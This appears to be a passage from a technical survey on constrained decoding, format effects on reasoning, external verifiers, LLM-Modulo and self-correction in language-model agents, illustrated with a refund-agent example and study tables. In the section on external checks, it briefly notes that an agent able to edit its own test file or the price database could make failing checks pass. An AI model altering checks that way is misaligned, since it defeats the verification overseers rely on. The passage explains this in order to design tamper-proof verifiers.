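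Calculating h exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible valid endings, which is usually impractical. Park and colleagues' ASAp method estimates it from failed attempts. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp starts like ordinary resampling but records each invalid output and removes its probability before trying again. This works well when a few errors account for most of the failures, but when there are many different errors, each one has to be sampled before it can be removed. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that ASAp can take thousands of samples to start converging.

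*GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model instead. The model writes under the mask during training and receives a reward for the finished output, so it can learn to avoid beginnings that the grammar later forces into bad endings.

Diffusion language models fill in several tokens at once, so masking each position separately can still produce invalid output. If a grammar accepts "1." and ".1", for example, the model can produce ".." because a full stop is possible in both positions. Dang and Ermon instead calculate the constrained distribution across all positions together at each step. On BFCL-Live, a test of function calls, this raised the accuracy of Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model chose the most probable tokens.

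Even without these methods, an engineer can use Z as a warning sign. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that masking changes the model's distribution most when Z is small at many tokens. In the refund example, Z is 0.9 after B but 0.1 after A. If the software reports these values, the harness could treat a very low one as a sign that the model would have written something else without the mask.

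Even perfect alignment only reproduces the model's relative probabilities for the valid outputs, so the model would still choose the refund 86% of the time if the customer wanted the exchange.

### Does asking for a format harm reasoning?

A model that must answer in JSON often has to solve the problem and format the answer in the same output. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that such restrictions significantly reduced models' ability to reason. When the models answered in ordinary language and converted the answer afterwards, most did about as well as with no required format. The paper also found that the restriction sometimes helped with classification. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash did clearly better on the medical diagnosis test DDXPlus when it used JSON mode.

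These experiments had problems. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt criticized their prompts and comparisons on behalf of .txt, a company that makes software for structured output. A later blog post, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, found his criticism convincing but still concluded that structured output can make models perform worse. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that some prompts told models to choose one of "four" options and then listed seven.

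A better test separates the effect of requesting a format from the effect of the mask that enforces it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) ran the same prompts with and without masking. They used competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic), and asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The table shows averages over these tests and formats, with the models' extended reasoning switched off.

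| Model | Accuracy in free text | Change when the prompt asks for a format | Change with masking as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 points | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
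| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The first six models have openly available weights. With the fullest version of the prompt, asking these models for a format lowered their scores by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered them by another 1.6. Three of the four closed models scored no lower when asked for a format, but four models are too few to say whether this is true of closed models in general.

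GPT-5.4 nano's result with masking comes from formats other than JSON. When the software forced it to write XML, its mathematics score fell by 59.4 points, because it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training for structured output concentrated on JSON. The older GPT-5 nano did well with the same XML prompt.

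They also argue that because masking lowers accuracy only slightly, better decoding methods could recover only a little. This does not follow in general. In the refund example, masking does slightly better than no constraint, yet alignment would add another 46 points. The argument is more plausible for their own tasks, because models that followed the format lost as much accuracy as models that did not.

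Unlike some other studies, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) did not find that asking for a format affects accuracy more than enforcing it with a mask. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points across three models. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B.

Masking can lower scores by 25 points despite Nguyen and colleagues' proof that it cannot do harm, because the proof holds the reasoning fixed. In many experiments, the model writes its reasoning inside the structured output, so the mask affects the reasoning too. For example, Lee and colleagues' XML grammar forbids the characters < and > in the text of the reasoning, so a model solving an inequality cannot write "x < 3". Nguyen and colleagues accept that the effect is unpredictable once a constraint removes some good lines of reasoning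 as well as bad ones.

The measured gain from masking also depends on how malformed output is scored. Lee and colleagues searched it for an answer, so a model without the mask could still get credit, while Nguyen and colleagues counted it as wrong. This helps explain some of the large gains the second group reports, such as Gemma 2 9B's rise from 0% to 86.7% on school mathematics problems in JSON. Without the mask, the harness could parse only 0.2% of the model's outputs. A more tolerant parser might have recovered many of the answers.

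### Restricting the shape, the answer or the reasoning

Nguyen and colleagues classify constraints by what they restrict. A format constraint fixes the shape of the output but lets the answer be any text. A validity constraint also excludes answers that cannot be right, such as a negative number of apples. A reasoning constraint controls how the model works towards its answer.

The tests covered eleven open models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names, so the validity constraint allowed only four-letter answers. The models in this table reasoned in free text before writing the answer in JSON.

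| Model | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

The format constraint made little difference because the models mostly followed the format without it. The validity constraint added as much as 17.4 points, partly by correcting copying errors. For example, one model correctly identified the letters a, a, d and y but then wrote "aaday". When the constraint allowed only those four letters, it wrote "aady".

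Limiting the refund agent to a list of the customer's own orders would have a similar effect. If the agent has reasoned correctly but miscopies a digit, the mask may steer it back to the right order. But if it has misunderstood the request, the mask may replace an invented order number, which the database would have rejected, with the number of a real order unrelated to the complaint.

The reasoning constraint made the model begin with "Let's think step by step". This generally improved scores on school mathematics and on problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's AIME score by 6.6 points. Engineers rarely know in advance which way of reasoning will lead to the right answer, so this kind of constraint is the hardest to justify.

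The prompt and the mask should also use the same words. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative" but allowed only alternatives such as "Enjoyable" or "Disappointing". Accuracy was 5.6 to 9.2 points lower than with a mask that allowed the requested labels. Similarly, if the refund agent's prompt describes "send back an item" and the mask permits only "create_return", the agent has to infer that they mean the same thing.

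### Reasoning first and constraining the choice

The studies disagree about the mask, but they agree that weaker models often do worse when they reason inside a structure, and that letting them reason first helps. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% whatever the format, while the smaller Haiku lost 36 points with JSON. Delaying the structure recovered 80–87% of the loss in the weaker models. Lee and colleagues found no loss in Claude Haiku 4.5 on their tasks, so an engineer should test the actual model and task rather than rely on the model's size.

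The simplest method is to have the model solve the problem with no mention of a format, then convert its answer to the required format in a second call. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons on open models and worsened them in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. However, it roughly doubles the number of tokens, and the conversion can introduce errors.

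Extended thinking, in which a model writes a hidden chain of reasoning before its visible answer, achieves a similar separation in one call. It improved results in 43 of the 72 comparisons and worsened them in 11. On writing tasks, asking for LaTeX still reduced performance, sometimes by more than it did without extended thinking.

*Thinking Before Constraining* describes another way to use a single call. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and then the mask takes effect. If an opening brace can act as the trigger, the mask may interrupt a model that was only using a brace in its calculations. This reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems by more than 30%. Nguyen and colleagues largely avoided the problem by using only the token that normally ends the model's reply as the trigger.

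With that trigger, Llama 3 8B solved 77.9% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 48.9% when it had to reason inside JSON and 74.7% when a larger model extracted the answer in a second call. For Gemma 2 9B, the corresponding figures were 86.9%, 84.2% and 86.5%. The structured part added only 5 to 20 tokens.

For the refund agent, the harness would let the model reason about the complaint and then restrict its choice to the currently permitted actions. The prompt has to explain "ask" and "none of these" as well as the other actions. Otherwise, the model may give those two too little probability for the software to choose them when nothing else fits.

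### Checking afterwards and resampling

The alternative is to let the model write the whole output, check it, and resample if it breaks the rules. This adds little computation when invalid outputs are rare. *Prove What You Can* (2026), which uses language models to break logic problems into steps, combines a provider's JSON mode with a check afterwards. If the check fails, the harness prompts the model once more with the error message. Of 4,085 responses, 34 (0.8%) needed the second prompt, and two of those still failed.

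The check is necessary even with a strict JSON schema, which describes the fields and the type of value each may hold. The schema in that system cannot require every step to have a different label, or allow a step to cite only earlier steps. For the refund agent, a schema can require an amount in pounds, but it usually cannot compare that amount with what the customer paid.

If the refund agent's attempts are independent and all its steps are alike, resampling until it proposes a permitted action gives the same 52.4% success rate as the proportional spread assumed earlier, and takes an average of 1.04 attempts per step. Masking the final choice could do better or worse, depending on how the blocked actions' probability is redistributed. But by the proof, the success rate per step can't fall below the original 90% if the mask permits the right action.

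Resampling fails when valid outputs are too rare. In the experiment described earlier, the small model that had to write household commands without a list produced an executable action on only 1.6% of its steps. At that rate it would need about 60 attempts for each action. Resampling also fails if the software always chooses the most probable token, because the same prompt then produces the same invalid output every time. The harness has to allow some randomness or change the prompt, and it needs a limit on the number of attempts.

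Masking guarantees that the model can still complete a valid output, but the model may reach its token limit before finishing one. With a format constraint, Qwen3.5-2B produced JSON that the harness could parse for only 88.4% of school mathematics problems, probably because it ran out of tokens on the rest.

Checking and resampling is probably the better default for a capable model that usually follows the format, because it preserves the model's relative probabilities for the permitted actions and doesn't interfere with its reasoning. Masking is more useful for small models that often break the format, and for short lists where one token determines the choice.

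### A valid call with the wrong content

Neither method can detect a well-formed mistake, and masking can make such mistakes more common. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters on simple synthetic tasks, producing 15,000 outputs. Enforcing a schema that contained only the answer, rather than asking for JSON in the prompt, increased the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%. However, the share of right answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, and the share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. One model, SmolLM2-1.7B, became more accurate with the schema because it was so poor at producing JSON without it.

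Ray also had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 requests into calendar entries. All of its outputs were valid with and without the mask, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when the software enforced the schema. Almost every error was a wrong duration. For example, the model entered a 30-minute meeting as 180 minutes, which a calendar program would have accepted.

Nguyen and colleagues' proof rules out the mask alone as the cause of this drop if both runs used the same prompt and permitted the same right answers. The published prompt names the tool but none of the required fields, yet every output without the mask contained all of them, so the two runs may have had different instructions. The decoding software may also have required an order or spacing of fields that the model would not have chosen. An engineer could easily make the same mistake when switching on a provider's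 structured output mode, and counting parsing errors would not reveal it. Ray recommends measuring accuracy with and without the schema on the software that will run the agent, and recording how often its outputs are valid but wrong.

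## Checking outputs with a verifier the model does not control

A calendar program will accept a 180-minute entry for a 30-minute meeting, and a payment system will accept a refund for the wrong kettle. To catch such mistakes, the harness has to check an output's content as well as its form. A model that has misunderstood a complaint once may well misunderstand it again if the harness asks it to check its own work. An external verifier can avoid this problem, although engineers use "external" to mean several different things.

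### Three meanings of "external"

A check can be external in three ways, and it may have one of these properties without the others:

- With separate computation, something other than the model works out the verdict. For example, ordinary code compares the refund with the price.
- With independent facts, the check uses information that the model did not supply. The price comes from the shop's database, not from the model's summary of the order.
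- With protection from changes, the model cannot edit the check or the data it reads. An agent that can rewrite prices in the database can make any refund pass.

An external verifier, as defined earlier, needs separate computation and protection from changes. Independent facts determine how much its verdict is worth.

A test that a model writes for its own code can repeat the model's mistake, even though the computer runs the test separately. Suppose the model wrongly believes that a refund policy covers delivery charges. It writes a program that refunds them and a test that expects the same result, so the test passes. If the agent can also edit the test file, it can remove a failure by changing the expected result. The harness can prevent this by locking the file, and an engineer can avoid the shared mistake by taking the expected amounts from past refunds that employees handled correctly.

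A second copy of the model does not provide usefully separate computation, because it had the same training and may misread the policy in the same way. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, warn that agents working together may share an error. The harness can give the second copy independent facts, such as the order record, and protect its instructions. But the second copy must still read what the first one wrote, and a persuasive explanation might influence its verdict.

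A checker that a model writes once and nobody changes afterwards is much closer to an external verifier. The move-checking code from the AutoHarness experiments, for example, did not depend only on the model's account of the rules, because errors from the games exposed mistakes in the code during development. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write checks for travel plans and schedules. After small corrections, these worked as well as the checks supplied with the test problems. An engineer can also review a fixed checker before using it, whereas reviewing a new verdict on every request is impractical.

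Letting the model write the checker's input each time is riskier. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), GPT-5 and GPT-4o translated plans into a formal language so that a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach, could test them. GPT-5 was much better at this, and only 6.87% of its cases ended without a verdict, compared with 34.61% for GPT-4o. However, some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan.

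| Check | Separate computation | Independent facts | Protection from changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the model wrote for its own code | Yes | Only if the expected results come from elsewhere | Only if the harness locks the tests |
| Second copy of the model | No | Only if the harness supplies them | Partial, since the first copy's text can influence it |
| Checker the model wrote, then fixed | Yes | Depends on how its developers tested it | Yes |
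| Model checker with input the model writes each time | Yes | No | No, since the model controls the input |

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never accepts an output that breaks the specification it checks, and complete if it never rejects an output that meets that specification. Neither property is enough by itself, because a verifier can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. Many useful verifiers are neither sound nor complete, so their error rates matter.

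The guarantee a sound verifier provides also depends on what its specification covers. In one of Gundawar and colleagues' tasks, the model must plan a day with as many meetings with friends as possible. The verifier checks that each meeting is feasible, but not that the plan includes as many as it could, so it can be sound and still accept a plan to meet one friend out of ten.

An agent can follow every rule and still do its job badly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, describes Agent-C, which uses a logic solver to keep an agent's sequence of tool calls within stated safety rules. Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100%, but raised its task utility only from 66.1% to 70.6%.

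For the refund agent, a verifier could confirm that the item belongs to the customer's order, that she can still return it and that the amount equals the price she paid. If the order contains two returnable items, a refund for the wrong one passes all three checks. To catch this mistake, the verifier would have to compare the refund with the customer's complaint, which is much harder to do in code.

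### What different verifiers can establish

| Verifier | What its approval can establish | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validator | The output has the required fields and types of value | The values, such as a £400 refund for a £40 kettle |
| Type checker | A program uses its data consistently with the declared types | What the program calculates |
| Unit tests | A program gives the expected results for the tested inputs | Its results for other inputs, or the expectations themselves |
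| Simulator | An action has the desired effect in the simulation | Anything the simulation leaves out or gets wrong |
| Plan validator | Every action in a plan is possible when its turn comes, and the plan reaches its goal | The description of the actions or the goal |
| Proof checker | A conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement matches what people meant |
| Database query | The records contain a certain value at the time of the query | The records themselves, or the choice of query |
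| Human | A person finds the output acceptable, including in ways nobody has formalised | Anything the person overlooks or does not know |
| Trained model | The output resembles those that were right in training | Unfamiliar cases, and sometimes familiar ones |

A proof checker gives the strongest guarantee, but only about the statement it receives. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes systems that use Dafny, a programming language whose verifier can prove that code meets the conditions written alongside it. In these systems, the model writes both the code and the conditions, so a successful proof shows that the two agree, but not that the conditions are what the user wanted. According to the survey, some forms of model checking also become impractical as plans get longer.

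A trained model can judge outputs that are hard to describe in rules. *GNNVerifier* (2026), for example, represents a plan as a graph and trains a neural network to find faulty steps and connections. It creates the training examples by introducing errors into correct plans. The verifier's feedback helped language models correct their plans, but the verifier may miss kinds of error that are absent from its training data.

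Humans can check almost anything, but they are slow and expensive, and they can make a model look better than it is. If someone who knows the answer keeps prompting a model until it answers correctly, that person has done the checking and probably some of the solving. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from people.

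The refund agent needs several kinds of verifier. Database queries can check the customer, the order and the delivery date, and later confirm that the shop has made the payment. Code can calculate the right amount. Judging whether the agent chose the right item, or whether its message is accurate, requires understanding the conversation, so the harness would need a trained model or an employee for those checks.

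### How LLM-Modulo works

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed a general design called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model suggests solutions and external verifiers, known as critics, decide whether to accept them. They developed it mainly for planning, where the task is to find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. It works as follows:

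1. The model receives the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. If a critic needs the plan in a special format, a component called a reformulator translates it. This component can itself be a language model.
3. Hard critics check whether the plan is correct, for example whether it stays within the budget. Soft critics judge its style or how well it suits the user's preferences, and these may also be language models.
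4. If all the hard critics approve, the harness can release the plan.
5. If not, a controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt, and the model tries again until it succeeds or reaches a limit.

Experts help build the critics once for each type of problem, and users fill in missing details of their own requests. Nobody has to prompt the model between attempts, so the Clever Hans problem does not arise.

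Kambhampati and colleagues claim that if the hard critics are sound, every plan the system releases is correct, however unreliable the model is. The system still depends on the model to produce a plan it can release, since the critics can only choose from what the model proposes. The translation in the second step is a possible weakness. If the reformulator makes a mistake, a sound critic may approve something other than the plan the user receives.

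Suppose a sound and complete verifier checks each of the refund agent's ten steps before it takes effect, and an employee takes over after any rejection. The agent still completes only 34.9% of requests, but it never issues a wrong refund. If the agent gets a second independent attempt at each step, it proposes the right action 99% of the time and completes 0.99^10 = 90.4% of requests. But if it always misreads a certain kind of complaint, a second attempt at those requests will also fail.

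In early experiments, a language model with a plan validator called VAL as its critic solved 82% of problems in Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, within 15 rounds. GPT-4 on its own had solved about 34% of a set of 600 Blocksworld problems. The system with VAL solved only about 10% of problems in Mystery Blocksworld, the same puzzle with misleading names for the objects and actions, because the model rarely suggested a plausible plan.

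Many standard planning problems don't require a language model. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that the conventional planner Fast Downward solved every problem in their standard Blocksworld and Logistics sets, taking about 0.12 seconds each. LLM-Modulo makes more sense when code can check a solution but engineers cannot easily describe the whole problem to a solver.

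### Results on travel plans and schedules

Gundawar and colleagues tested LLM-Modulo on 180 travel requests from the Travel Planner benchmark and on three types of scheduling problem from Natural Plan. The model had up to ten rounds, and the critics were the benchmarks' own checking code. Each cell shows accuracy with a single prompt, then with LLM-Modulo.

| Task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
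|---|---|---|---|
| Travel Planner | 2.8% → 15.0% | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
| Trips between several cities | 6.2% → 12.1% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
| Meetings with friends | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
| Calendar appointments | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

All three models improved on every task, but the generator was still a serious limitation. With LLM-Modulo, GPT-4o solved six of the 200 ten-city trips and GPT-4o mini solved none.

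The comparison also favors LLM-Modulo, which had ten attempts instead of one and could use code written for the benchmark. A shop would have to write its own critics, which would probably miss some of its rules. Even so, the critics made a practical difference on Travel Planner. On its own, GPT-4o gave users a faulty itinerary about 92% of the time. With the critics, it gave them no itinerary about 76% of the time, which is disappointing but less likely to leave them stranded.

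Valmeekam and colleagues then tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. They used harder problems and again allowed up to ten rounds.

| Task | Alone | With a verifier | Cost alone | Cost with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, at least 20 steps | 23.6% | 98.2% | $52 | $139 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 12.7% | 43.6% | $43 | $203 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64% | 94% | $27 | $56 |
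| Travel Planner | 10% | 65% | $68 | $432 |
| Trips between ten cities | 4% | 15.5% | $131 | $535 |

The verifier made the system much more expensive to run, but the system also solved more problems. For Travel Planner, the cost per correct itinerary was about $3.79 without the verifier and $3.69 with it. A cheaper model with a verifier can sometimes do as well as a more expensive model alone. On calendar appointments, GPT-4o mini scored 97% with a verifier and up to 50 rounds, for $2.48, while o1-mini alone scored 94% for $2.70.

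A plan validator cannot show that a problem has no solution, even if it rejects every plan the model proposes. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 impossible Blocksworld problems. It recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a complete but invalid plan for 54. In a version of Blocksworld with random names, it claimed that 11.5% of solvable problems were impossible. A harness that lets the model answer "impossible" therefore needs another way to check that answer.

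The models in these experiments are now two years old. Current models would probably solve many of the same problems without help, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. But the argument about sound critics does not depend on which model is used.

More recent experiments often divide the work differently. In *SokoBench* (2026), GPT-5-mini only had to describe a Sokoban puzzle in a formal language. A parser checked the description and returned any errors, and a conventional planner then found the solution. This tests how well the model translates a puzzle for a solver, but not how much a newer model gains when critics check its own plans.

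### Can a model check its own work?

Asking the model to check itself would be much easier, since nobody would have to write a verifier. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model receives no outside feedback. Its supporters often assume that checking an answer is easier than finding one, as it is for many problems in computer science.

Kambhampati doubts that self-criticism helps a language model. He thinks the model guesses whether an answer is correct, just as it guesses the answer, rather than running a checking procedure. Experiments from 2023 supported this view. In one that Kambhampati and colleagues describe, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same colour. It was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. Self-criticism made the results worse, because GPT-4 sometimes rejected a correct solution and replaced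 it with a wrong one.

Cai and colleagues point out that these results apply to specific models, prompts and tasks, so they do not show that self-correction always fails. Kambhampati's argument is also less convincing for models that reason at length. In their o1 paper, he and his co-authors call o1 an "approximate reasoner", unlike earlier models.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods of self-correction on roughly 100 problems from each of seven datasets. In one method, Self-Refine, the model criticises its answer and then revises it. Averaged over the models tested, this raised accuracy from 75.1% to 81.8% on competition mathematics and from 18.6% to 40.7% on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA. The GPQA gain is hard to interpret because the starting score is below the 25% or so expected from random guessing, as the questions normally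 have four options. The second prompt may have fixed problems with the answer format.

Reflexion, in which the model writes a comment on its attempt before trying again, lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 86.5% to 67.6% without external tools. With tools, accuracy rose to 89.9%. DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues classify as a reasoning model, gained little from self-correction on most tasks.

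In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks that suit self-correction. One was SAT, where the model has to make a logical formula true by setting each variable to true or false. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires putting the values into the formula. The researchers also used difficult reasoning questions from the BBEH benchmark.

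| Model | SAT, before and after revision | BBEH multiple choice, before and after revision | BBEH answers fixed | BBEH answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 27.8% → 26.5% | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 35.0% → 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 7.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 42.0% → 47.8% | 15.5% | 9.8% |
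| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% → 100% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 4.0% | 2.9% |

Self-correction clearly worked on SAT, where no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from correct to incorrect. On the multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed about one answer in eight but made slightly more correct answers incorrect. Models generally gained more on BBEH subtasks whose answers were easier to verify, although other language models judged how verifiable each subtask was.

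These tests do not compare self-correction with simply trying again, so a second attempt may account for part of the improvement. More importantly, an external verifier works perfectly on SAT. After revision, Mistral Large still gave wrong answers to 35% of the SAT problems, and a few lines of code would have rejected all of those answers.

The word game Codenames has no such simple check. The model gives a one-word clue to help a partner guess the right words. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. Four other models scored higher after revising their clues, two of them significantly.

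Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but they may have more trouble finding the ones they do make. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites Li's finding that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors. Stav and colleagues' results on the open-ended BBEH questions partly fit this finding. Gemini 3 Pro fixed about 9% of its wrong answers, while the much weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fixed about 24%.

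### When someone else appears to have made the mistake

Whether a model objects to its own mistake may depend partly on how the harness presents the mistake. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false statement, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into a model's reasoning. They kept the problems on which the model did not correct the statement without being prompted, then asked it to look for mistakes. In some versions, the harness also repeated the statement word for word as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory.

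Repeating a false statement from the model's reasoning under a different label often made the model much more likely to reject it. Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected the false statement in 16.7% of mathematics problems when it appeared only in the model's reasoning, and in 70.0% when it also appeared as a memory entry. For Llama-3.3-70B, the rate rose from zero to 86.7%. Repeating the statement within the model's own reasoning barely helped, so the label mattered more than the repetition. At least one label produced a significant improvement in ten of twelve combinations of model and problem type.

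Qwen2.5-72B also adopted the false statement in about 83% of mathematics problems when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but in only 3.3% at most when it had an external label. But that lower rate rose to 70% when the prompt told the model to treat its memory as true and not verify it.

These results suggest that a harness should present a proposed action to the reviewing model as someone else's work, rather than asking "are you sure?" in the same conversation. But relabelling hardly changed the model's final answers. It made the model much more likely to point out the mistake, but the model had often already worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. The experiment also used only 30 problems in each combination, and most of the models are now old. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, identified the mistake every time even without a new label.

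The researchers also knew which statement was false because they had inserted it. In normal use, the harness would first have to find the error. A model may also be better at rejecting an inserted falsehood than a mistake that follows from its own misunderstanding.

### Untrained and trained verifiers

Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice, Act Once*, compared an untrained verifier with a trained one for agents that do household tasks in simulated homes. Their method, verifier-guided action selection (VeGAS), works like this at every step:

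1. The agent proposes 16 actions, each with its reasoning.
2. A verifier judges each proposal five times, reasoning briefly before it answers yes or no.
3. The harness carries out the action with the highest share of yes votes.

The agent and the verifier both started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that can process images. The researchers had already trained the agent on successful examples. For the verifier, they tried the original model and a version trained to recognise mistakes.

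They had few examples of mistakes to train the verifier on, so they used OpenAI's o3 to rewrite successful runs with realistic errors, such as fetching an apple instead of a banana or using a microwave without opening it. o3 also explained why each action was right or wrong, and the verifier learned from these explanations.

| Verifier | LangR tasks completed | EB-ALFRED tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
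| None | 65% | 44% |
| Untrained model | 64% | 44% |
| Trained model | 71% | 49% |

The untrained verifier brought no benefit. The agent often proposed a good action, but recognising it was difficult. On LangR, at least one of ten proposals was correct 89% of the time, according to o3. Training the verifier helped even when the agent was a much larger model. With the small trained verifier, Qwen2.5-VL-72B completed 38% of the EB-ALFRED tasks instead of 30%, and InternVL-3.5-38B completed 35% instead of 24%.

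An untrained verifier may still be useful if it is a more capable model. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, language models criticize a plan and the system revises it in response. These critics reached up to 90% recall (the share of errors they found) and 100% precision (the share of objections that were justified). VeGAS shows that a small general-purpose model needs training to judge household actions reliably, but this may not be true of every model.

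VeGAS also requires up to 96 model calls for each action. Many of these calls can run at the same time, so the time per step rose only from 3 seconds to about 8, but the extra computation still costs money.

The trained verifier is only partly external to the agent. When Singhi and colleagues removed the camera image from its input, leaving only the agent's proposed action and reasoning, success stayed at 71% on LangR and fell only from 49% to 47.5% on EB-ALFRED. They suggest that the agent's reasoning already describes the scene well enough. But if the agent mistakes a ball for a sponge, a verifier without the image has no independent information to correct the error.

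VeGAS always carries out the highest-scoring action, even if the verifier rates all 16 proposals as wrong. That may be acceptable in a simulated kitchen, but a refund agent should ask the customer a question or pass the case to an employee when no action reaches a minimum score.

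## When a verifier accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones

A verifier makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong output, and a false rejection when it rejects a right one. The value of its approval depends on how often it makes each error and how often the model's outputs are right before they are checked. The same verifier can therefore be very useful at one step of a task and nearly useless at another.

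### How much an approval is worth

Let p be the model's accuracy, a the share of right outputs that the verifier accepts, and b the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. An attempt is right and accepted with probability pa, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)b. The share of accepted outputs that are right is therefore:

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose the refund agent's verifier accepts 98% of right actions and 20% of wrong ones. With the closed action space, the agent proposes the right action 93.75% of the time. If it resamples independently until the verifier accepts an action, the accepted action is right in 0.91875/0.93125 = 98.66% of cases. All ten steps are then right in 87.4% of requests, compared with 52.4% without the verifier.

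Now suppose a customer describes her purchase so confusingly that the agent finds the right item only 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 49 of the 50 right ones and 190 of the 950 wrong ones, so an accepted action is right only 20.5% of the time. If one of the ten steps is this hard, the whole request succeeds 18.2% of the time.

The verifier multiplies the odds that an output is right by a/b, which is 4.9 here. The odds rise from 15:1 to 73.5:1 at an ordinary step, and from 1:19 to 4.9:19 at the hard step. For 90% of accepted actions to be right at the hard step, a/b would have to be 171, so the verifier could accept no more than 0.57% of wrong actions. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same formula for a verifier that accepts every right answer, and shows that the share of accepted answers that are wrong always grows as the model's accuracy falls.

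Further attempts do not change this share. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the chance of ending with a right output after at most N attempts is the share above multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the N. At the hard step, this gives:

| Attempts allowed | Accepts a right action | Accepts a wrong action | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 19.0% | 76.1% |
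| 5 | 15.3% | 59.2% | 25.5% |
| 20 | 20.4% | 79.2% | 0.4% |

When the harness makes 20 attempts, it almost always acts, usually wrongly, on a case it would usually have passed to an employee after one attempt.

Resampling leads to more wrong actions even when every step is ordinary. If an employee took over after the first rejection, the agent would complete about 43% of requests correctly, take a wrong action in 9% and hand over 48%. With unlimited resampling, it completes 87% correctly but takes a wrong action in 13%. Most shops would probably accept the additional errors for small refunds, but perhaps not for large ones.

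### Why unlimited attempts cannot rescue a weak model

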